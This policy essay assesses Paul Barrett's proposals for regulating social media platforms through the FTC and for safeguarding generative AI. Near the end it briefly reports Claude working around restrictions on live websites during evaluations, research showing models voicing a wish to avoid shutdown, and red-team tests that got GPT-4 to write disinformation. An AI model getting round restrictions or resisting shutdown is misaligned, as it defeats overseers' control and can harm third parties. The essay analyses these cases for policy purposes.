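The center presented its views on Section 230 and the First Amendment to the Supreme Court. In *Gonzalez v. Google*, relatives of a student killed in the 2015 Paris attacks sued over YouTube's recommendation of Islamic State videos. The center argued in its *Gonzalez v. Google Amicus Brief* (2023) that an exception to Section 230 for lawsuits about recommendations would in effect undermine the whole law.

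The brief is compatible with Barrett's position a year earlier, when he wanted Congress to allow some lawsuits over amplified content. Congress could limit those lawsuits to a few named harms, while a court ruling on recommendations in general would have exposed platforms to lawsuits over nearly everything they rank. The Court decided the case in 2023 without saying how far Section 230 reaches. Courts have since let some product liability and negligence claims against platforms go ahead, according to Insurance Journal's *FTC Probing YouTube Over Social Media Policies* (2026).

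The NetChoice cases mattered more for the white paper. They tested Florida and Texas laws that restricted platforms from removing posts and required the largest ones to explain their moderation decisions to users. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *NetChoice Amicus Brief* (2023) argued that the limits on moderation violated the First Amendment, but asked the justices not to give the industry immunity from all regulation. In *My Amicus Brief in Moody v. NetChoice and NetChoice v. Paxton* (2023), the law professor Eric Goldman took a harder line on the duty to explain, treating it as a tool of censorship in its own right that courts should not review leniently.

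The center got most of what it asked for. In July 2024, the Supreme Court sent both cases back in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, compared a platform's choices about posts to a newspaper's choices about articles and said Texas could not impose its own preferences. For the duty to explain, however, she told the lower courts to ask whether the required disclosures "unduly burden expression", a much easier test to pass than strict scrutiny, which laws usually fail.

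Barrett's disclosure rules therefore have a reasonable chance in court, if complying with them is not too expensive. His requirement that platforms enforce their rules adequately is more likely to be struck down, because it goes beyond disclosure. A similar law for newspapers would let a federal agency decide whether a paper employed enough fact-checkers to keep the promise in its slogan. Most judges would quickly strike down such a law, and *Moody* gives them reason to treat platforms the same way.

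### Promising less

If the law punishes broken promises, a company could also comply by lowering its standards and promising less. Barrett and Warnke conceded that sites such as Gab and Rumble, which advertise how little they moderate, might not have to change their policies. They thought the big platforms were extremely unlikely to lower their standards, because spam, pornography and hate speech would drive away users and advertisers.

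That forecast has been accurate for spam and pornography. It has been less accurate for the political and medical falsehoods that worried Barrett most, because Meta cut back its American fact-checking and automated screening in 2025. Under his proposed statute, Meta would not have broken any promise as long as it updated its rules first. Musk had already loosened Twitter's rules on misinformation and hate speech after he bought the company.

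Under the disclosure half of the proposal, even a platform that promised nothing would have to reveal how its ranking system works and what kind of content reaches large audiences. The resulting embarrassment might do some good. Barrett gave the example of platforms prioritizing engagement, which he thought they would find hard to justify in public.

### A speech rule under another name

If the FTC audited Facebook's enforcement of its ban on hate speech, somebody would have to review a sample of posts and decide which ones are hateful. If FTC staff did this, the government would be judging speech. If they accepted Facebook's own judgments instead, they could not detect its errors. An independent auditor might avoid both problems, but the white paper does not propose one for this purpose.

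Barrett answered that the government would only check whether the system existed and worked as the company said, and would not hear appeals over individual posts. He and Warnke expected the law to survive if judges saw this as ordinary consumer protection. Under strict scrutiny, the law would need a compelling purpose and narrow means, and they cited its procedural design as proof that it was narrow.

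The proposal's weak point is its stated purpose, which includes protecting people from hateful speech and political disinformation. The paper's first sentence states the goal of reducing such content, and a company's lawyers would quote it prominently in court. Congress could write a more neutral law aimed only at making companies tell the truth about their services, but it would then struggle to explain why exposure to lawful posts is an injury.

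FIRE, a free speech group, has since written that consumer protection law is "no talisman against the First Amendment". It was arguing against the FTC's current chairman, Andrew Ferguson, but the point applies equally to Barrett's proposal.

### When the FTC adopted the theory

Barrett and Warnke recognized that a president could misuse the power they wanted to give the FTC. They imagined an FTC chairman "harassing Facebook, YouTube, or Twitter" on behalf of a president who felt the platforms had wronged him. They argued that presidents can also abuse the tax authorities and the military, and that the possibility of abuse "can't be a determinative argument" against letting an agency do its job.

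Something close to that scenario began three years later. Ferguson, whom President Trump had made chairman, had already complained in his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) that an FTC report on social media ignored "pervasive political censorship", including the banning of Trump. On 20 February 2025 the agency opened a public inquiry into "tech censorship" (Gilman, *Antitrust at the Agencies*, 2025). It invited users to report cases in which a platform had departed from its own stated policies. It also objected to "opaque or unpredictable internal procedures" that gave users little explanation or chance to appeal (Lenhart and Broniatowski, *Scientists Respond to FTC Inquiry into Tech Censorship*, 2025).

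Barrett and Ferguson both object to platforms breaking their promises about content moderation, and procedural adequacy covers both men's concerns. Barrett worried about posts that a platform's rules forbid but the platform leaves up, whereas Ferguson worries about posts that the rules allow but the platform takes down.

By late August 2026, the FTC was in the final stages of preparing a possible complaint against YouTube, according to Bloomberg. The complaint would accuse YouTube of suspending or demoting channels for posting content that its rules had seemed to permit, according to Tubefilter's *A rumored FTC complaint would accuse YouTube of misrepresenting its content moderation* (2026). Bloomberg's sources did not identify the channels, and the FTC had not accused the company of anything. Ferguson said in Aspen that month that platforms may choose their rules but must then follow them,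 according to a Ukrainian translation of the Bloomberg report, *Федеральна торгова комісія США розслідує діяльність YouTube через політику соціальних мереж* (Сизов, 2026).

Insurance Journal says there is little precedent for using consumer protection law in this way. Barrett's statute would have supplied the missing authority, removed Section 230 as a defense, and paid for a larger staff to pursue the case. His ban on content decisions by the agency might not have helped YouTube much, because an agency can choose which company to check while saying it is only checking consistency.

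Most critics of the inquiry object to the theory behind it as well as to Ferguson himself. Edlin and Shapiro (2025) say in *The FTC Is Threatening Free Speech* that his approach politicizes the agency and misreads antitrust law. TechFreedom's *The FTC Risks Jumping Into First Amendment Quicksand* argues that an investigation meant to change a platform's moderation violates the Constitution just as an order would. *The New Jawboning* (2026), from the law and economics think tank ICLE, describes the FTC and the FCC as coercing private speakers. ICLE wants Congress to narrow both agencies' discretion, the reverse of what Barrett recommended.

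Courts have offered some protection. In May 2025 the FTC began investigating Media Matters, a liberal watchdog that had reported on ads appearing beside pro-Nazi posts on X. Media Matters sued in June and won a preliminary injunction on 15 August (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, 2025). The judge thought the investigation looked like political retaliation and called it a "straightforward First Amendment violation" (The Washington Times, 2026). The injunction supports Barrett's view that abuse is a risk to manage. Still, Media Matters had to go to court to halt the investigation, and a company with a merger awaiting approval might rather change its moderation quietly than sue.

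### An agency the president controls

In 2022 Barrett described the FTC to Hendrix as an independent agency. At the time, the law let a president remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump fired the Democratic commissioner Rebecca Slaughter in March 2025 without alleging any of these. She was told only that keeping her was inconsistent with the administration's priorities, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

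On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the removal was lawful, overruling a 1935 precedent that had protected FTC commissioners. The majority reasoned that the agency exercises executive power when it issues rules, decides cases and sues companies, so the president must be able to dismiss its commissioners.

The ruling weakens Barrett's proposal more than the inquiry does. A later chairman could close the inquiry, but Congress can no longer give the FTC's leaders the job security that made it seem safe to give the agency this power. Moving the work to a new commission would not help, because enforcing rules against platforms would be an exercise of executive power there too. The Court did uphold protections for Federal Reserve governors that day, though it cited the central bank's "distinct historical tradition", which a social media regulator would lack.

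The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests that Congress could still require a quorum or a supermajority vote before a commission acts. For Barrett's purposes, a supermajority of all five FTC seats would be the more useful safeguard, since a president could satisfy a rule that counted only sitting members by firing opposing commissioners. In August 2026 the only commissioners were two Republicans, Ferguson and Mark Meador. A five-seat rule would have stopped them from suing YouTube or taking any other action the rule covered.

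Barrett does not appear to have commented publicly on the FTC's inquiry. His 2022 reply is correct in that any enforcement power can be abused, and that risk alone is no reason to reject enforcement. But the danger is greater when the power concerns political speech and the standard is as loose as "adequate", whereas a tax auditor has a tax code to apply. The disclosure rules would be safer to enact now because they leave an unfriendly chairman less to interpret.

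### The bills

The white paper endorsed no single bill, though Barrett was most enthusiastic about the Trahan–Schiff bill. He and Warnke also praised the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, under which the FTC and the National Science Foundation would have given approved researchers access to company data, and the Honest Ads Act, which would have extended the disclosure rules for broadcast political ads to the internet. All three bills expired without passing when the Congress considering them ended in January 2023.

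Barrett had told Hendrix that the parties might agree on something very narrow, such as an exception to Section 230 for child pornography. Congress later passed a different narrow law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires platforms to let victims request the removal of certain nonconsensual sexual content and to comply within 48 hours. The FTC (2026) told a Senate committee that platforms had to meet these requirements from 19 May 2026, and that it was building a website to collect complaints about those that did not.

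The act gives the FTC a moderation procedure to enforce, much as Barrett wanted. But Congress itself specified which content the procedure covers and set a deadline anyone can check, so the agency does not have to decide whether a platform's whole moderation system is adequate.

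## Safeguards for generative AI

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Congress had passed none of the social media bills Barrett favored. In *Safeguarding AI*, Barrett and Hendrix (2023) treated that failure as a warning. Social media companies already had enormous economic power and political influence by late 2017, when Congress began debating how to control them, and five years of hearings produced no law regulating them.

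Generative AI seemed to be following the same path as social media, only faster. ChatGPT had 100 million regular users within two months of its release. Microsoft estimated that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year in advertising. In a statement carried by AIwire's *New NYU Report Identifies Tangible Threats Posed by Emerging Generative AI* (2023), Barrett warned against letting another part of the industry "become pervasive and highly influential" before anyone had dealt with its dangers.

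In May 2023, more than 350 AI executives and researchers signed a one-sentence warning that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Barrett and Hendrix replied that large language models, the systems behind text chatbots, posed no such threat by themselves. They thought the best way to prepare for more dangerous systems was to regulate the harms of those already on the market.

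By contrast, *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) disputes the common belief that rapid technical change calls for equally rapid lawmaking, and treats hasty law as a danger in itself. The history of social media doesn't settle whether lawmakers should act quickly, because in 2007 Congress would have written a social media law with MySpace in mind.

### The eight risks

Barrett and Hendrix named eight risks: premature release combined with corporate secrecy, disinformation, cyberattacks, fraud, privacy violations, bias and hate speech, hallucination (a model's invention of facts or sources), and further decline of the news business.

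Their most striking evidence on disinformation came from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. Its testers told GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to imitate Russian and Chinese state media, health hoaxers and well-known conspiracy theorists. GPT-4 produced false or misleading claims in all 100 attempts. The test showed that OpenAI's safeguards did little to stop someone who was trying to generate disinformation. It didn't measure how often ordinary users received false claims or whether readers would believe them.

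The medical evidence was less alarming than its inclusion in a list of dangers suggested. Harvard researchers gave OpenAI's system 48 descriptions of patients, and it diagnosed 88 percent correctly, compared with 96 percent for physicians and 54 percent for people without medical training. It did worse at judging how urgently a patient needed care. For someone who can't see a doctor, these results are arguably a reason to use the chatbot.

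The report quoted a warning about cyberattacks from Europol, the EU's police agency, that criminals with little coding knowledge could get malicious code by breaking a request into innocent-looking steps. AI capabilities have since advanced well beyond that. In April 2026, Anthropic said its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found "high-severity vulnerabilities" in every major operating system and web browser, according to Paul, Weiss' *A Model Too Powerful to Release* (2026).

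Barrett and Hendrix also found a familiar labor problem in OpenAI's reliance on outsourced Kenyan workers, who took home $1.32 to $2 an hour for labeling violent and sexual material to train a filter to detect it.

### Nine recommendations for two kinds of danger

The report makes nine recommendations, the first four for companies and the other five for government. If regulating present harms also prepares governments for a catastrophe, most of the nine should help with both problems.

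| Recommendation | Use against present harms | Use against catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose training data and tests | Exposes bias, copying and private data | Lets outsiders check the tests for dangerous abilities |
| Test before release | Catches errors and harmful answers | Catches dangerous abilities before the public has them |
| Label AI output | Helps people spot fakes and scams | Little |
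| Make models interpretable | Could explain bias and invented facts | Could reveal goals the developers did not intend |
| Enforce existing law | Punishes fraud and broken promises | Little, because most cases follow an injury |
| Strengthen the FTC or create an agency | Provides steady supervision | Useful if the agency can demand tests or block a release |
| Mandate transparency | Makes disclosure compulsory | Makes disclosure compulsory |
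| Pass a privacy law | Limits the data companies collect | Little |
| Fund public research computing | Pays for independent studies of bias and error | Pays for independent safety research |

By this count, six recommendations serve both purposes and three serve only the first. None aims mainly at preventing catastrophe. The report included no recommendations to protect models from theft or to limit the training of more powerful ones, and it barely covered how a company may use a dangerous model internally before releasing it. Its recommendations were therefore a useful start on the larger danger, but "best preparation" was too strong a description.

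### Disclosure and labels

Europe and California have gone furthest in requiring disclosure. OpenAI had refused to say what went into GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Companies also had a legal reason not to list their sources, since the owners could then demand payment. *Longtime AI critic Gary Marcus sees a ‘Shakespearean tragedy’* (Confino, 2024) covered a report that revealed widespread scraping of copyrighted data.

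Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. A California law with a similar requirement took effect in January 2026. These summaries disclose less than Barrett wanted, because a developer can say it used news sites without saying which articles it copied. The AI Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, although LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points to legal uncertainty about which incidents count.

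Labeling has been technically harder. OpenAI's detector recognized only 26 percent of AI-written text, and the company withdrew it in July 2023, a month after the report appeared. The AI Act takes a more promising approach by requiring developers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read. It set August 2026 as the starting date, though the EU moved to give products already on the market a few more months. California passed a narrower law covering images, video and audio from large providers. Labels still don't stop propagandists who use a downloadable model and remove the mark.

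Congress appears to have passed no general disclosure law or labeling law for AI, and federal officials have tried to restrain states that regulate AI themselves. In November 2025, congressional Republicans tried to use the annual defense bill to override state AI laws, according to LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (2025). President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation the next month. Olivier Sylvain, a Fordham law professor interviewed in Hendrix's *A Critical Look at Trump's AI Executive Order* (2025), expects the order to fail in court.

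### Why companies still can't explain their models

Barrett and Hendrix wrote that designers should not release a risky system if they can't explain why it acts as it does. Applied strictly, that rule would have kept every major chatbot off the market since 2023.

Interpretability research tries to supply the missing explanation. This is hard partly because a neural network can store more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron often helps represent several unrelated things. Anthropic researchers demonstrated this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), using networks that were tiny compared with frontier models.

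In December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team was moving away from trying to explain models completely and toward safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. The team had found it difficult to fully explain a model's mechanisms but was having more success translating its internal activity into readable text. Anthropic already runs monitors that use these translations, but the team does not think them reliable enough to be a primary defense.

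As a more practical fallback, the report recommended testing models for bias and other flaws even before anyone understands how they work. The industry does roughly this now. Testing works less well for rare or concealed behavior, where understanding the mechanism would help most.

### Existing law and a new regulator

The FTC's ban on unfair and deceptive practices applies to chatbot companies as it does to other businesses, and Barrett and Hendrix wanted the agency to use it immediately. The agency's enforcement has been erratic. In December 2025 it set aside its year-old order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake customer reviews, but by summer 2026 it was investigating two of the leading AI developers.

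The FTC confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic said the investigation could be costly and change how it designs its models.

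Barrett had asked for almost exactly this use of existing law. But it comes from an agency whose commissioners the president can now dismiss at will, and a company may change a model either to protect customers or to please the White House.

For steadier supervision, Barrett and Hendrix proposed either a digital branch of the FTC or a new agency. They drew on Senator Michael Bennet's bill for a Digital Platform Commission and on a plan by Mark MacCarthy of the Brookings Institution for one regulator of social media, online marketplaces, search, app infrastructure and advertising technology. They would have added general-purpose AI, since companies such as Google and Microsoft operate in several of these businesses. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) describes a wider split between people who want new AI laws and institutions and people who would adapt existing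 law. Barrett wanted to start with existing law and then create the new branch or agency.

Congress had not given the White House the power to block an AI model, but the White House still intervened over the release of Mythos. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, who called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime." Trump also signed an order setting up voluntary government testing of the most advanced models, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

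This supports Barrett's view that Congress should write the rules before an emergency. It fits less well with his larger theory that oversight of dangerous AI would grow out of rules for everyday harms. Years of complaints about bias and fraud had not produced the new federal measures, which Paul, Weiss' *When Models Are So Capable They Can’t Be Released* (2026) links to national security concerns and to Anthropic's statements about Mythos.

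The last two requests have made little progress. The privacy bill that the report urged Congress to revive had cleared a House committee in 2022 and then expired. A successor stalled in 2024, and the United States still appears to have no general privacy law. In January 2024, the National Science Foundation opened a pilot program that gives academics computing power, some of it donated by companies, but the program has far fewer resources than the companies the academics study.

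### Should developers prove safety before release?

Barrett and Hendrix wanted developers to keep AI systems in the lab until they had proved them "safe and effective" for their intended use. Executives answered that only the public could find all the faults. "You can't build the perfect product in a lab," said Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2023 that a developer might have to release a model to a million people to discover some of its abilities. He also worried that he could unknowingly build a model that was very good at cyberattacks.

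The report could draw on failures in early releases. Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientists, after three days because it invented research papers. Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft said it fixed the problem within 24 hours. Because the harm was small and quickly fixed, the episode could equally support an argument for gradual deployment.

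That argument fails when a company can't undo the damage. Meta shared the code for its LLaMA model with vetted researchers in February 2023, and within days someone leaked it on the message board 4chan, after which no safety test could undo the leak.

The report compared AI with new drugs, but the comparison supports the companies more than Barrett allowed. A drug trial usually tests one treatment for one illness, whereas people use a chatbot for homework, legal questions and loneliness, so nobody can prove it safe for every use. Drug companies also test on people, starting with small groups and moving to larger ones. The important difference is that they need a regulator's approval to sell the drug. Under a similar system for AI, companies would release powerful models in stages, and an outside body would have to approve each stage.

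Mythos followed that pattern in part. Anthropic learned of the model's hacking ability without a mass release and gave access to a restricted group of partners under Project Glasswing. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the restriction sounded necessary. The episode weakens Amodei's earlier argument, at least for abilities that a developer knows to look for.

Barrett's proposal needed rules for lab testing as well as for release, because testing carries its own risk. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

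Barrett returned to the subject in June 2024, after current and former OpenAI employees accused the industry in a public letter of taking undue risks. PBS's *Current, former OpenAI employees warn company not doing enough* reported that the employees wanted more openness about research and stronger protection for whistleblowers. In the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Barrett saw the letter as support for his case against testing generative AI on the public and told readers to press Congress for systematic regulation.

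Barrett does not appear to have published anything substantial on AI since he left the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. His former colleagues have continued to argue for regulation in the center's *Quick Takes*. In December 2025 they wrote that Trump's order on state laws creates "a dangerous regulatory vacuum", and in January 2026 they called for international regulation after users of the chatbot Grok made fake nude images.

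### Can a language model threaten humanity?

Barrett and Hendrix relied on Calvin Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, for their claim that language models do not endanger humanity. Newport found it reassuring that these models work by predicting the next word. He wrote that a super-intelligent system might appear one day, but "it won't be in the form of a large language model."

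That was far too confident. Next-word prediction describes how a model produces text and sets no obvious limit on what the text can accomplish. To predict the next line of a working attack program, a model needs some competence at attacking computers. Developers now also train models to complete long tasks and connect them to software tools that act on their output. A regulator would have to deal with the same product even if, as one could argue in Newport's defense, the danger lies in the whole system and not in the language model at its center.

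The report itself gave a reason for doubt by citing Anthropic research in which training on human feedback made models express a greater desire to avoid being shut down. Barrett and Hendrix noted that models in 2023 could not resist shutdown, but said the tendency would be far more troubling in a system that could act in the physical world. Models that act on live websites are closer to such a system.

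No model has yet come close to causing extinction. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026, the evaluation group METR tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models had been low that July, mainly because the models were not capable enough. METR gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Newport's reassurance about existing models may therefore still hold, but only until companies build the more capable models they are working hard to develop.

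Some researchers think this should come before everything else. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 percent, though he considers current models low-risk. Anyone who accepts a similar figure will care much more about tests and interpretability than about labels and privacy.

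The opposing worry is that talk of extinction gives governments an excuse to neglect existing laws. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* argues this about Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit and treats a speech by Vice President Kamala Harris as a counterpoint to the summit's focus on existential risk. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason for calm in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). According to Curl's summary in *AI Policy and the Legal System*, they hold that AI's social effects depend on how widely people adopt it, and that the outside world limits what it can do. If they are right, governments will have time to adapt rules as harms appear. Mythos is a difficult case for them because an attacker can exploit a browser flaw without waiting for businesses to adopt anything.

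Barrett's mistake about language models weakens his order of priorities more than his practical proposals. Outside testing and public research would be worth having whether or not he was right about the models. But his case for dealing with today's harms first depended partly on the belief that the dangerous system would be a different and later kind of machine. That system now looks more likely to be a successor to the chatbots he was writing about.

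### The 2024 elections

Barrett was less worried about AI's effect on elections than many others. In *Digital Risks to the 2024 Elections*, Barrett, Hendrix and Richard-Carvajal (2024) argued that the leading technological threat was the spread of false, hateful and violent content on social media, ahead of new content made with AI. They pointed to platforms' retreat from earlier commitments. Elon Musk had fired about 80 percent of X's staff, and Meta had cut its elections team from more than 300 people to 60 by late 2022.

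The report still treated AI as a serious risk. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a probably fake recording on Facebook appeared to capture a party leader discussing how to buy votes. Facebook's rules banned certain manipulated videos but not audio. The report recommended that companies label AI content and set up a shared clearinghouse for identifying deceptive material.

Many people expected worse. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, predicted that using AI tools for disinformation would become mainstream in 2024. *Don't Panic Yet* cites a survey in which 86 percent of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information.

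The feared wave of convincing fakes mostly did not appear. By October 2024, the Atlantic Council (2024) had found that few deepfakes had the impact observers feared and that people treated most of them more like memes than evidence. It cited Microsoft analysts who saw many propagandists returning to simpler techniques that had worked before. After the elections, Kapoor and Narayanan found in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024) that half the cases involved no intent to deceive, and that the makers of the deceptive ones could have produced similar content cheaply without AI.

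These findings support Barrett's low ranking of AI but don't show that he was right to rank platforms first. The best case for that ranking came from Romania, whose constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election in December 2024 after intelligence agencies described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the leading candidate. It remains unclear how many votes the campaign changed.

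Later research suggests a danger that most people were not watching for, which is that chatbots can sway voters through conversation. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had Americans discuss the 2024 presidential race with a chatbot. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect researchers had measured for political ads in earlier elections. The participants had agreed to the conversation, and a campaign would struggle to get millions of opponents to do the same. But people who already ask chatbots about politics have such conversations voluntarily, and they would learn nothing new from a label identifying the text as AI-generated.
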